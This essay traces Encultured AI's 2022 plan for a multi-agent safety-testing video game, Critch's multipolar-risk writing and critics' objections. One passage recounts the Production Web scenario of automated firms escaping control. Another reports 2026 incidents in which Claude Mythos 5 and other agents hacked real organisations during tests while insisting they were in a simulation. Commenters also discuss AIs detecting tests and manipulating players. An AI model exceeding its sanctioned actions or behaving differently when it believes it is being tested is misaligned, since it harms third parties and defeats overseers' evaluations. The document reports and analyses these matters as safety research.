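# Encultured AI's 2022 plan for a multi-agent video game and its turn to healthcare

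## The founders and the risk they wanted to address

Encultured AI is a small for-profit company in Oakland, California. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher who runs the company, started it with the computer scientist Nick Hay in 2021. In 2022 the company announced an online video game in which researchers could test how AI systems treat people, groups of people and each other. By October 2024 it was working on AI for patients instead, under the name HealthcareAgents.

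The founders wanted to advance existential safety, or x-safety, which is work meant to keep AI from causing human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In the first post about the plan, Encultured AI called itself a start-up "with a public benefit mission" and offered researchers a place to run benchmarks, which are fixed tasks or sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems.

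The founders published their plan on the discussion forum LessWrong, whose *Encultured AI (org)* entry lists the company as a public benefit corporation. Encultured may have incorporated outside Delaware, but the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter is a fair guide to the general idea. Under Delaware law, such a company is a for-profit corporation whose founding certificate names at least one public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit, and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, against the stockholders' financial interests. This lets directors put the mission ahead of some profit, but outsiders have almost no way to hold them to it. Directors must report to stockholders on the benefit at least every two years, but they need not publish the report unless the company's own rules require it, and in a private company only stockholders with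 at least 2% of the shares can sue over how the directors balance these interests.

Critch finished a doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2013. He co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on decision-making, and he traded stocks in New York. From 2015 to 2017 he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the control of advanced AI. He then joined Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where he worked full-time until 2021. According to his own page, his role at Encultured began in 2021 and became full-time in spring 2022, when he cut his university research to about a day a week.

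Hay earned his doctorate at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who has also written with Critch. According to The Org's *Nick Hay* profile, he studied metalevel control, the problem of how an agent can learn to manage its own computations, and later worked on control at the AI company Vicarious. He is also interested in what people who want to build AI safely can learn from the cognitive sciences.

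The third name is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and Kazaa who now invests in start-ups. He co-founded two organisations concerned with catastrophic risk, the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute (Future of Life Institute, *Jaan Tallinn*). His role in Encultured's founding is unclear. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) calls both Tallinn and Hay his cofounders. But when a reader of the first 2022 post congratulated Critch on founding the organisation alone, he replied that he had founded it with Hay, without mentioning Tallinn. Only Critch and Hay signed the 2022 posts. Tallinn may have joined later, or he may simply not have helped write the plan.

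### Why one obedient machine is not enough

Critch says he works on extreme risks because other researchers are shy of discussing them, so the risks get less study than their importance deserves. He gives the same reason for co-writing a long research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, with David Krueger, then at the Université de Montréal. Critch and Krueger (2020) observed that most technical work on catastrophic AI risk had concerned one person giving a task to one AI system, which they called single/single delegation. In their notation the number of people comes first and the number of AI systems second, so single/multi is one person directing several systems, multi/single is several people sharing one system, and multi/multi is many of each. A company or government counts as a single person if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as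 one.

Critch and Krueger expected that if researchers solved the single/single problem, so that a powerful system reliably did what its user wanted, the arrangement of one person and one machine would not last long. Outsiders would want a share of control over such a powerful system, and its creators, who might never have discussed what to do if they succeeded, could disagree about how to use it. The creators could also make money by selling copies, and rival groups would have strong reasons to build their own. Critch and Krueger called this prediction the multiplicity thesis. If it is right, solving the single/single problem soon leads to a multi-agent situation, in which there are several decision-makers, human or artificial, whose actions affect each other.

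That could still turn out well, and Critch and Krueger gave examples of people coordinating over technology. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, and a loose community of engineers with no formal hierarchy has governed the internet's basic protocols. Critch and Krueger also gave two discouraging examples. In the First World War, generals had machine guns and mustard gas before they had tactics to suit them, and the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 resulted from trading algorithms that competing firms were running against each other. They also asked readers to imagine that ten years from now half of all people can think a thousand times faster than today. Science might advance much faster, but pollution and grabs for power might increase too, and obedient AI in many hands could unsettle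 the world in a similar way.

The examples on both sides are loose comparisons. The Montreal Protocol dealt with a narrow family of chemicals, and the flash crash was a financial accident that threatened nobody's survival. Critch and Krueger did not claim to know which view was right, but they judged it wise to work out the technical problems of many people and many AIs before the world urgently needs the answers.

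They also described how many systems could cause human extinction with no single culprit. If autonomous corporations came to run mining, manufacturing and finance, and could keep an economy going among themselves, people would have nothing left to bargain with. Even without hostility, an economy that nobody could stop would probably damage something people cannot live without, because humans need a narrow range of temperature, air, water and food, while machines already operate under the sea and on Mars.

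### The Production Web

A year later, Critch (2021) turned that possibility into a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Critch wanted a concrete picture of multipolar risk, the danger that comes from many AI systems and institutions interacting, with no one system taking over. The *Andrew_Critch* page on GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong, dates the post to 31 March 2021.

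The story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing software firms use it to build "management assistants". The software analyzes a company's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that it can direct their staff without them, and even settle quarrels. It spreads through nearly every industry and in some companies replaces the chief executive. Companies that hold back start to fall behind competitors that use it.

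The most automated companies also close deals fastest, and they form a small economy spanning materials, real estate, construction and utilities. New manufacturers join them, with robots that can build almost anything. Together these companies, which Critch calls the production web, can supply all their own needs and no longer depend on anyone outside the group. One of them then develops an "engineer-assistant" that writes software, including better versions of the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

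For a while people benefit because goods are plentiful and very cheap, so nobody intervenes. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Competition law is little help, since it is based on harm to consumers, who are plainly no worse off. Even the companies' own boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are sure that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are everywhere, heavily defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then have no reason to keep people content. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen dwindle until nobody can survive.

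Critch told the Production Web story several times, rearranging the events but keeping the same ending. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies. Their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. Critch calls such a pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to run its course whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Someone who wanders off will hurry to catch up, and it hardly matters who is in front. In the Production Web, competitive pressure keeps the process going.

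The story arguably still depends on the older problem, because Critch makes the software's real objectives an opaque product of its early training, so each company's AI is already pursuing something its owners never chose. If each system had done what its owners wanted, some owners would presumably have called a halt. Critch's answer is that a company that halts loses its business to a competitor that doesn't. The outcome then depends largely on whether companies and governments could agree to slow down together, which the history in ARCHES does not settle. Critch wanted work both on AI systems with strong preferences against human extinction and on ways for companies and countries to deal with each other that reduce the pressure to produce.

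Critch thought few people were equipped for the second job. He complained that there was almost no overlap between researchers who took extinction seriously in technical terms and those who studied group behaviour in technical terms. The latter group was large and growing, particularly in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where researchers let several artificial agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment and watch for alliances, languages or the overuse of a common resource. Critch hoped the two groups would mix. He also told versions of his stories in which events moved faster, including one where a war breaks out because one country's automated attack detector malfunctions. He suggested that some AI researchers might find it easiest to start with these, because a computer scientist can specify the whole situation when machines make most of the decisions.

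### From game theory to a company

In the 2024 essay, Critch recounts how these worries led him to start a business. He began working on the control of AI in 2012, at first by building and funding a community of people who were aware of the problem. While doing research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2015 and 2016, he concluded that multipolar risks would be even more neglected than the risk of a single runaway system, because they are harder to turn into definite research problems. His argument is about where an extra researcher would do the most good, and it does not depend on multipolar risk being nearer or more likely.

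His first approach was open-source game theory, the study of strategic choices by programs that can read each other's code. A standard puzzle in this field is how two programs can safely cooperate when each would gain by cheating the other. One solution is a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two copies of this program will cooperate, even though each must first prove that the other will. This follows from a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If a proof of it existed, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists, and both programs cooperate. In 2016 Critch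 extended the result to programs with limited computing power. In a 2022 list of related research, Encultured AI described that work as partly motivated by existential safety.

Critch does not explain why he moved on from this method, but it has an obvious limit, since people have no source code for a machine to read. He says his next step was "video game environments tailored to include caretaking relationships". He wrote this after the company had turned to healthcare, so hindsight may have made the progression seem somewhat neater than it was. The caretaking idea does predate that turn, since the first 2022 post proposed experiments with AI systems that look after creatures with some of the features of living things.

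He also changed his mind about the kind of organisation the work needed. He writes with regret that it took him most of the years from 2012 to 2021 to see that he should be building a business. A company that sells something helpful earns the money to help more people, and he had come to believe that this loop could change whole industries. He had ended his 2021 post with a call for more research and had not mentioned starting companies, though Encultured was founded that same year.

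Critch and Hay set out the plan in four posts in August 2022:

- **8 August:** In *Encultured AI Pre-planning, Part 1: Enabling New Benchmarks*, they describe the testing platform and the safety research they want it to support.
- **8 August:** In *Encultured AI, Part 1 Appendix: Relevant Research Examples*, they list researchers and papers in those areas, ARCHES among them.
- **11 August:** In *Encultured AI Pre-planning, Part 2: Providing a Service*, they compare six kinds of product that could bring human users to the platform, and favour a video game.
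- **18 August:** In *Announcing Encultured AI: Building a Video Game*, they announce the game, give the principles they mean to follow in making it, and invite job applications.

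## The research the platform was meant to support

Critch and Hay wanted their platform to serve several kinds of safety research. In the first post, Encultured AI grouped these by who was already working on them: AI researchers, people concerned with existential safety, or researchers in both groups.

| Group | Topics | Who was working on them in 2022, in the founders' view |
|---|---|---|
| Trending | Truthfulness, preference learning, interpretability, robustness | AI researchers who were thinking explicitly about x-safety |
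| Emerging | Cooperative AI, multi-stakeholder control | AI researchers and x-safety researchers, with little overlap |
| Missing | Life-aligned helpers, culturally-grounded AI | AI researchers, few or none of them with x-safety in mind |

The founders relied on their own judgement rather than counting papers, and the line between "emerging" and "missing" is blurry. In the appendix, Encultured AI acknowledged that both camps had already paid attention to culturally-grounded AI, which by the founders' own test should have made it "emerging". They found that technical safety work on it was missing. The appendix has no entry for life-aligned helpers.

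The trending topics are the familiar core of AI safety. Researchers try to build systems that are truthful, learn what people want, keep working well in new situations, and have inner workings people can understand. Examples in the appendix include Paul Christiano's 2017 method for training systems on human preferences and Chris Olah's interpretability group at the AI company Anthropic. The founders thought the world would be better if at least a fifth of AI researchers moved to these topics. They planned to let outside researchers run experiments on these topics with the platform's users, with the users' knowledge. They also expected a commercial benefit, since people value products they can trust.

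### Same goal, unstable cooperation

Cooperative AI is AI designed to improve cooperation among people and AI systems without harmful collusion among the systems. Encultured AI cited a result that giving agents identical goals does not always lead to stable cooperation, and that "36% or more" of simple symmetric games have this problem. The founders thought this mattered for safety partly because a standard model of an AI assistant is a game in which the person and the machine receive the same payoff.

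The result comes from *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022), which Critch co-wrote. It concerns players who share a payoff and follow the same strategy, as copies of one program would. Suppose two copies must each choose heads or tails without communicating, and both score 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Since they run the same program, they cannot arrange for one to take heads and the other tails. The best they can do is flip fair coins, which earns 0.5 on average. Neither copy gains by changing alone, because any choice has an even chance of matching a coin flip. But both do better if one favours heads and the other favours tails. If each picks its favoured side 60% of the time, the average rises to 0.52, and if each always picks it, the average reaches 1. The paper uses nearly the same game, with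 two self-driving taxis choosing between passengers going home and passengers going to work.

Their main theorem shows that if the players share a strategy that they cannot improve by all making the same small change, then no player can do better by changing alone, even drastically. But the shared strategy can still be unstable if players change together in different ways. Leaving aside games with certain kinds of ties, a best shared strategy is unstable in this sense exactly when it involves chance, as the coin flips do.

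To see how common this is, Emmons and colleagues generated 100 games for each combination of two to five players and two to five actions. When they drew the payoffs at random, between 36% and 60% of the games were unstable, depending on the size of the game. In a second class of games, where the players always do best by all choosing the same action, 0% were unstable, and a third class with a similar structure gave nearly identical results. Encultured's "36% or more" is therefore right for random payoffs but too broad for simple symmetric games as a whole. It is an open question how often real situations resemble the random games.

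Even when instability means that the players could do better, they can end up worse off if they change strategies without agreeing who will do what. If each coin-flipper receives a tiny bonus for heads, both switch to heads, match every time and lose nearly all their payoff. Emmons and colleagues made similar worst-case changes to the payoffs in their unstable random games and let all the players react at once. The average loss ranged from 56% to 90% of the expected payoff.

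Communication removes much of the difficulty. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that when players have the same goal, one can announce a move and the others can follow. This requires time to talk and a shared understanding of what the words commit each player to. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on the American rule of pulling right for an ambulance and another on the Indian rule of pulling left. The two blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulated encounters, while copies without this training did so in 2 of 40. The researchers expect such failures to become rarer as systems get better at communicating and at predicting each other. They do not expect the same of conflicts between systems with different goals, and the companies in Critch's Production Web story have different goals because they are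 rivals.

### Two owners, one machine

Multi-stakeholder control means letting people with different values share control of one AI system. The founders meant this to include even competing geopolitical factions. If two such parties cannot agree on how a joint system should behave, each may build its own and race the other. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, tried to make the joint system more attractive by working out what the parties should want from it.

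A simple proposal is to give each party's interests a fixed weight and have the machine maximise the weighted total. Critch proved that if the parties disagree about how the world works, this can leave both worse off, by their own estimates, than they need to be. To avoid that, the machine must estimate what is good for each party using that party's own beliefs. It must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the machine later observes.

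Suppose two people begin with weights of 0.5 each, and an event occurs to which one had given a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. Multiplying each person's weight by their probability gives 0.4 and 0.1, and rescaling these to add up to 1 gives new weights of 0.8 and 0.2. After a second event with the same probabilities, the weights are about 0.94 and 0.06. The better forecaster's *wishes*, as well as their predictions, now count for far more.

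Critch explained this feature as a way of settling bets. In his example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 27 (90% of 30). Both prefer the bet, which no robot with fixed weights can offer.

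But Alice and Bob cannot both be right about the colour, so one of them gets 30 and the other gets nothing, when sharing would have given them 40 in total. The bet appeals to both only because each expects to win. The loss hardly matters with a cake, but two governments sharing a powerful machine would be agreeing that one of them may lose nearly all its influence, and the loser would have a strong reason to break the agreement. Critch acknowledged other gaps. His condition does not ensure fairness, because a machine that serves one party and ignores the other can satisfy it. He also assumed that the parties know each other's beliefs, although in practice they might gain by misreporting them.

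Encultured found little else of this kind. The appendix mentions a gardening robot that many web users could steer together and a large academic literature on voting and fair division, most of it written without existential risk in mind. Encultured judged that technical research on whether sharing control of AI would reduce existential risk "basically doesn't exist".

Researchers have since done much more on related questions. Hammond and colleagues found in 2025 that the vast majority of safety research still dealt with one AI system, often serving one person. They called having one AI act for several people a partial solution to the problems of many AIs, and cited later papers on negotiable reinforcement learning. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, gave interaction among AI agents its own place on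 an agenda with more than 100 contributors, but noted that developers had yet to apply the known techniques to the most advanced systems. On shared control, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes several ways of combining people's values, including aggregation and written constitutions, and cites findings that no single objective can satisfy everyone. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that the set of shared preferences shrinks rapidly as more people take part. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) counts only six papers that bring AI safety and AI ethics together on the collective safety of many systems. Most of the new work concerns whose values a system should follow and how AI agents should behave towards each other. On the separate question of whether shared control would make extinction less likely,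 Encultured's verdict still looks close to right.

### Helpers for living things

In much AI theory, the person a machine serves is an abstract agent with goals but no body. Encultured AI wanted its caretaking experiments to fill this gap. The founders described the features of living things they had in mind and gave broad aims for the tests, but they didn't specify tasks or scoring rules.

The simplest feature is soft embodiment. People have soft bodies, which a machine can accidentally injure. The founders noted that researchers on prosthetics, surgery and remote-controlled robots deal with this problem, but seldom with existential safety in mind. In a game, for example, a helper might have to carry a soft creature over rough ground. Researchers could record the greatest pressure on the creature's body as well as the time taken, since a fast helper might be crushing it. This kind of injury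 is only indirectly connected to extinction, but it resembles the worry in ARCHES that a machine economy could destroy conditions that human bodies need and machines do not.

The founders also wanted to test health at several scales. A person can have diseased cells or organs, a troubled mind or a bad relationship, and can live in an unhealthy community or amid dangerous relations between countries. The founders thought people had good reason to use the word "health" at all these levels, and they regarded research on AI fairness as work on the health of society. Their broad design was to build benchmarks that test whether an AI can help at several scales at once. One could imagine a helper that gives food to any creature in a village who asks for it. Researchers would measure how well fed each creature is and whether the creatures still share food with each other after the helper leaves.

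Defining health becomes harder at larger scales. Doctors largely agree on what a healthy cell is, but people disagree about what makes a healthy country, often for the same reasons they disagree about how an AI should behave. Anyone designing a benchmark for the health of a community would have to take a side or find a way to combine the competing views, which brings back the problem of multi-stakeholder control.

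The founders' most ambitious idea concerned boundaries, by which they meant the limits within which a living system functions, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin or home, a country's territory, or the line between acceptable and taboo subjects. They believed that respect for boundaries would often be a more precise aim for safety research than the common aims of stopping an AI from causing side effects or pursuing its goal too hard. A robot told to avoid side effects might treat moving a stone in an empty field and moving a chair in someone's house as equal disturbances, whereas a robot that respected boundaries would be careful about the house. They also thought some principles for respecting boundaries were simple enough to carry over between species and scales.

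The founders' evidence at the smallest scale came from the biologist Michael Levin, who studies how cells maintain the body's pattern. Neighbouring cells exchange signals through channels called gap junctions. According to the founders, Levin's research shows that opening and closing these channels can return genetically cancerous cells to healthy behaviour, or make healthy cells form tumours, without changing their genes. They concluded that cancer depends closely on how cells manage their boundaries. If so, a healthy boundary has to let some things through, since a cell that stops exchanging signals with its neighbours may be dangerous. An AI would therefore need to know when to cross a boundary as well as when to stay outside.

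For whole animals, the founders drew on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, whose textbook *Affective Neuroscience* traces many emotions to brain structures that mammals share. In a 2016 paper with Gopal Sarma, Hay had argued that Panksepp's findings should inform work on giving AI human values. By 2022 he and Critch believed that evolution had built some important values into mammals as emotional rules for managing the boundaries between individuals. They listed nurturance, lust, playfulness, fear, anger and separation anxiety. They also linked to videos of people getting along with lions and bees, but only as illustrations.

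Levin's and Panksepp's work supports the idea that boundaries matter to cells and to mammals. It gives much less support to the claim that the same principles apply to both. It gives almost none to extending those principles to countries, because countries have neither gap junctions nor a mammal's brain. Several emotions on the founders' list, including anger and lust, also drive animals to violate each other's boundaries.

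Researchers could test the claim in a virtual world. For example, a helper might learn to gather wood around the homes of creatures that warn off intruders by raising their arms. Researchers would count how often the helper enters a home uninvited and how quickly it leaves after a warning. They would then move it to a settlement of creatures that warn intruders by turning away. If it adapted faster than a helper without the earlier training, that would be some evidence that it had learned a general principle and not just the first creatures' signals.

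The founders added that living things are imperfect, in that their bodies and habits are seldom the best solution to any simple problem. A helper that assumes otherwise will misread them. A test might give a creature a habit of taking the long way home and check whether the helper asks about it, leaves it alone or forces the creature onto the shorter path.

### Learning a culture

People rely on thousands of languages and customs that they must learn from others, whereas cats around the world use much the same body language. Encultured AI called this learning cultural acquisition and argued that it is a large part of how people come to share values, especially in childhood. Culturally-grounded AI would learn and respect human culture in a similar way.

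The founders proposed that developers test AI systems in simulations of simplified human-like cultures, not only among independent agents. They also wanted AI systems to take account of how people learn values from each other, and to avoid pushing a culture in directions its members would not want. In the appendix, Encultured AI cited existing work on parts of this. A team at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had built agents that pick up behaviour from others in a virtual environment. Gillian Hadfield, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others had modelled "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare but can help a group learn to enforce the rules that do.

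In one possible experiment, a new AI agent arrives in a village where people greet each other in a fixed way and never enter a certain grove. Researchers could count how many meetings with villagers the agent needs before it follows both customs, and check whether it also stays out of a second grove that the villagers avoid. They could look for unwanted influence by comparing the village a year later with an identical one that the agent never visited. Human players would make the test harder because they would bring customs that no designer had written.

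Tests of cultural knowledge have since become common for language models, but few resemble this one. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined 20 such tests and criticised many for treating culture as a set of fixed facts, whereas anthropologists see it as something people practise and change. A simulated village would at least have let researchers watch a culture change. But its customs would still have been simplified by a designer, and success there might be weak evidence of behaviour in a real town.

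### Starting with a physics engine

Encultured AI decided to begin with a physics engine, the software that calculates how things in a virtual world move, collide and bend. The founders' brief explanation was that they wanted the platform to handle the missing topics and to allow "high-bandwidth interactions" between people and artificial agents, meaning exchanges that carry much more information than a few typed commands.

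Those topics seem to call for a world with detailed physics, where researchers can directly measure whether an agent injures a body, breaks through a wall, or teaches a newcomer a gesture. Text-only agents have no bodies or physical surroundings in which to do these things. In the second post, Encultured AI also listed the ability to test physical assistance through simulation as an advantage of video games.

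Research on the emerging topics had no such need. Critch derived his rule for shared control using pen-and-paper mathematics, and Emmons and colleagues thought a modern laptop could reproduce a smaller version of their experiments. By starting with physics, the founders chose the part of their agenda that was least developed and would take the most engineering before anyone could run an experiment.

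## Why a video game, and what critics said

Critch and Hay wanted people to take part in their benchmarks. In the second post, Encultured AI gave the example of testing whether an AI system can align its values with another agent's, which is more interesting if that agent is human. The founders first considered paying people to use the platform. They wanted to keep the work from being too annoying, partly for the participants' sake and partly so they could pay less. Then they thought of offering something people would want anyway, and looked for a service whose users might not mind a lot of experiments.

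### Six possible services

Encultured compared six services on four criteria. The first was whether a service could grow safely, meaning that the company could follow market incentives and still end up with something that suited its goals. The second was whether the service would be a good source of training data. The third was whether powerful countries would have little reason to worry when a rival got better at it. The fourth was whether researchers could use it to test how well an AI helps someone who has a body.

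| Service | Safe growth | Training data | Geopolitical effect | Tests of physical assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Possible | Weak | Fairly stabilising | Suitable |
| Social media | Possible | Good | Not very stabilising | Unsuitable |
| Therapy | Possible | Hard to get, because of privacy | Unclear | Unsuitable |
| Education | More difficult | Good | Not very stabilising | Unsuitable |
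| Healthcare | Likely | Hard to get, because of privacy | Fairly stabilising | Suitable |
| Video games | Likely | Good | Potentially stabilising | Suitable, in simulation |

Agriculture appealed to the founders because governments worry less about a rival's farming than about its aerospace industry, but the founders saw no good way to attract many users to a farming tool. Social media had plenty of users and suited experiments with language models, but had little room for experiments with soft bodies. A therapy or coaching tool had the same drawback and would also have meant handling sensitive data. In education, the buyers are mostly parents and governments and most users are between 5 and 25, so a company could grow by pleasing the buyers instead of the users. One country might also see another's educational AI as a propaganda tool.

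The founders wrote that healthcare "came close to being our top choice". Making prosthetics or other wearable devices would help real people with real bodies, and countries are not especially afraid of each other's medicine. The founders ruled healthcare out because the bureaucracy around privacy law made health data hard to get. They added that groups such as OpenMined, which develops ways to study private data without exposing it, were working to change this.

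Healthcare matched or beat video games on every criterion except data, and it involved real bodies, which a game could only simulate. The founders therefore chose a game largely because of a legal obstacle over data, and that obstacle might ease. Their comparison also left out how hard each service would be to build, which became one of their critics' main complaints.

The founders argued that games attract many people, allow all sorts of activities and can include simulated bodies. They also thought a game company's interests could match its users' very closely, because players pay only for what they find fun.

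### An AI that ruins the fun

A week later, Encultured AI announced the game and proposed a test in which researchers would add an experimental AI to a shared world that many people were enjoying in different ways. The AI might ruin the game openly, by wrecking what players had built, or subtly, by changing the game's culture in ways they disliked. If it ruined the game for everyone, it probably shouldn't act on its own in the real world either. The founders wanted people to learn such lessons where little was at stake.

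The plan depended on the game becoming popular. A large and varied group of players would give researchers a community to test an AI in, and the company would open the platform to outside institutions. The company said on its website that it expected a growing number of researchers to move into safety work over the next decade or so, and it wanted to have increasingly difficult tests ready for them. If the game succeeded, Encultured could eventually challenge the leading AI companies to have their systems play "in a way that humans end up endorsing". The founders didn't say why those companies would accept, though presumably turning down a well-known public test would have been embarrassing.

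In *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, Thomas and Eli (2022) connected the game to Critch's worries about competition. If several developers have similarly powerful AI, each may skip safety checks for fear that another will release its system first. A standard test that makes failures visible could help, and building one does not speed up AI progress the way direct work on AI systems can.

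The founders never said how they would measure whether an AI had ruined players' fun. An AI might fail the test because it traded too well and drove players away, even if it posed no danger outside the game. Another might pass by flattering players, without being safe. The basic test allows for the second case, because the founders treated failure as a reason to hold an AI back and did not say that an AI that passed was safe. But the challenge to AI companies would have little value unless passing was also some evidence of safety.

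Critch and Hay did not expect the game to save the world and asked readers not to judge it by that standard. They did not want as much power as it would take to move humanity from an unsafe path to a safe one.

### The founders' principles

The announcement listed principles that the founders hoped other game companies would follow. Fun appears at the beginning and end of the list. The founders wanted players' sense of fun and developers' creativity to guide most product decisions, and they wanted the work itself to be enjoyable.

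They also committed that, however the product developed, they would maintain its value as a platform for experiments, especially ones that help humanity deal with AI.

The other principles concerned harm. The game would reward cooperation more than other games do. If players demanded violence, the founders might allow it, but only alongside rewards for finding ways to avoid it. They promised that nothing in the game would be capable of conscious suffering, a capacity they thought unlikely in the AI of 2022 but possible later. They would also take care to prevent a self-improving AI from forming inside the game and escaping onto the internet, though they considered this extremely unlikely with the technology they planned to use.

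### Whether the game itself would do good

Readers raised objections under the second post and the announcement. One disputed the claim that a game company's interests match its players' interests, since such companies gain by making games as addictive as they can without provoking a backlash. No other commenter under the second post answered this. The objection is strong because people often pay for things they later regret. The founders had noticed a similar problem in education, where the buyer and the user are different people. In a game they can be the same person, but players may not approve the next morning of what they wanted at midnight. In their challenge to AI companies, the founders themselves set a higher standard than sales, which was what people would "end up endorsing".

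Another reader asked how Encultured could compete while pursuing aims other than giving players what they want. Someone replied that safety testing might be part of what players want, presumably because a game is better when its AI characters behave well. That is plausible for characters who help or trade with players, but players might not welcome a researcher's badly behaved experimental AI.

A third reader thought the game needed to be good for the world even without its experiments and data. The founders had partly accepted this in the announcement, where they counted players' enjoyment as morally valuable. This standard matters most if the research fails, because the game would then be the company's only contribution to the world.

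Another concern was that gamers pay for faster chips, which AI developers can also use, so one commenter suggested a simple visual style that would run on cheap machines. Nobody seems to have replied. A single game would hardly have affected the chip market, but detailed physics would have made it harder to keep hardware requirements low.

Another reader asked who sat on the board, who had invested, and how the company would choose between its finances and its mission. That discussion contains no answer either. Encultured's status as a public benefit company would not have answered these questions, since such companies can keep most of these decisions private.

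### An AI that knows it is playing

One commenter argued that if members of the public played the game, any AI of roughly human ability would realise it was in a game, because hardly anybody would try to hide it. There would then be "basically no reason" to expect its behaviour in the game to match its behaviour outside. The AI might also manipulate gullible players. A small group of experts could keep tighter control, but they would produce much less training data.

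A second commenter agreed about the danger, and thought the public game should include only AI systems that had already passed careful checks, while researchers tested new ones in high-security settings. This would have removed much of the plan's appeal, because the most useful systems to test are the new ones whose behaviour nobody yet knows, and the crowd of ordinary players would never have encountered them.

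Thomas and Eli doubted the plan for a different reason. The main author thought the hardest safety problems appear only when an AI is already powerful enough to take control, so failures in a game would come too early to be informative. The author made an exception for a world where AI improves slowly, failures are obvious in the game and developers can fix them fairly easily.

Later evidence supports part of the first commenter's argument. In September 2026 Anthropic analysed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. Anthropic found that the models tended to explain away signs that the internet was real. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. When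 researchers reran parts of that episode with clearer signs that it wasn't, the model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but its actions changed little until the evidence was unambiguous.

The commenter in 2022 feared that an AI might behave well in a game and badly outside it. These models behaved badly in the real world while asserting that they were still in a simulation. Their behaviour gives the founders' test some support, since an AI that is reckless in what it calls a simulation may be reckless in reality too. The support is limited because the models were carrying out assigned hacking exercises without their usual safeguards, which is very different from playing a game with strangers.

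In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer Claude models took harmful actions less often, and when they did, they had first stated that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic was cautious about applying the result to real situations. If an AI had burned down a village in Encultured's game because it was only a game, researchers would have had the same difficulty inferring how it would act in reality.

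A similar incident occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in a routine cybersecurity test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October, AISI published an investigation of why the model involved, Mythos 5, had done this. AISI runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, so its incident, like Anthropic's, happened under very different conditions from those of an ordinary game.

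The commenter was probably wrong that behaviour in a game has almost no connection to behaviour outside it, but nobody yet knows how to measure that connection. Anthropic says that designing tests that give a representative picture of how an AI will behave in real use is an open research problem. In 2022 the founders hoped that a large, lively game would provide such a picture.

### The difficulty of making a game

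The most detailed criticism came from a reader who had tried for years to make games and never finished one. The reader pointed out that online games with many players are very hard to build, and that the founders had written a lot about AI but almost nothing about what players would do. Their website did not advertise a job for a game designer. The reader estimated an 80% chance or so that the founders would be shocked by the difficulty and give up within a year, and advised them to build AI for existing studios in exchange for permission to run experiments.

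Others replied that the team included Brandon Reinhart, a professional game developer since 1998. He had worked on *Unreal Tournament* at Epic Games, then spent 12 years at Valve, where he helped lead work on *Team Fortress 2* and *Dota 2*. The critic admitted missing this on the website but still had no idea what the game was about. A designer of games that mix competition and cooperation added that even experienced developers underestimate how much thought a new kind of game needs.

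Reinhart's record answers the complaint about inexperience, but it was still unclear what the game was. The founders' posts describe research topics, a physics engine and a set of principles, but no rules or goals for players. Thomas and Eli put the company at about three people, which is very few for building an online world with a new physics engine. Encultured later dropped the game, but that alone doesn't prove the forecast right, because the forecast also included a reason and a deadline.

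Several readers asked why Encultured needed a new game. One suggested putting an AI into *Minecraft* or *Terraria*, popular block-building games that programmers can easily modify. Others recommended joining the volunteers behind *Veloren*, a similar open-source game, or starting with a text-only game, which would be cheaper and suit language models. Under the second post, someone proposed using a real community of people living near each other instead of a game.

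The founders do not discuss adapting an existing game in their posts. Their research agenda partly justifies building a new one, since a text game or a world of rigid blocks could not easily show whether a helper is crushing a soft creature. But *Minecraft* already has homes, territory and groups of players with their own customs, so the founders could have used it to begin research on boundaries and culture much sooner.

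### Experiments in existing games

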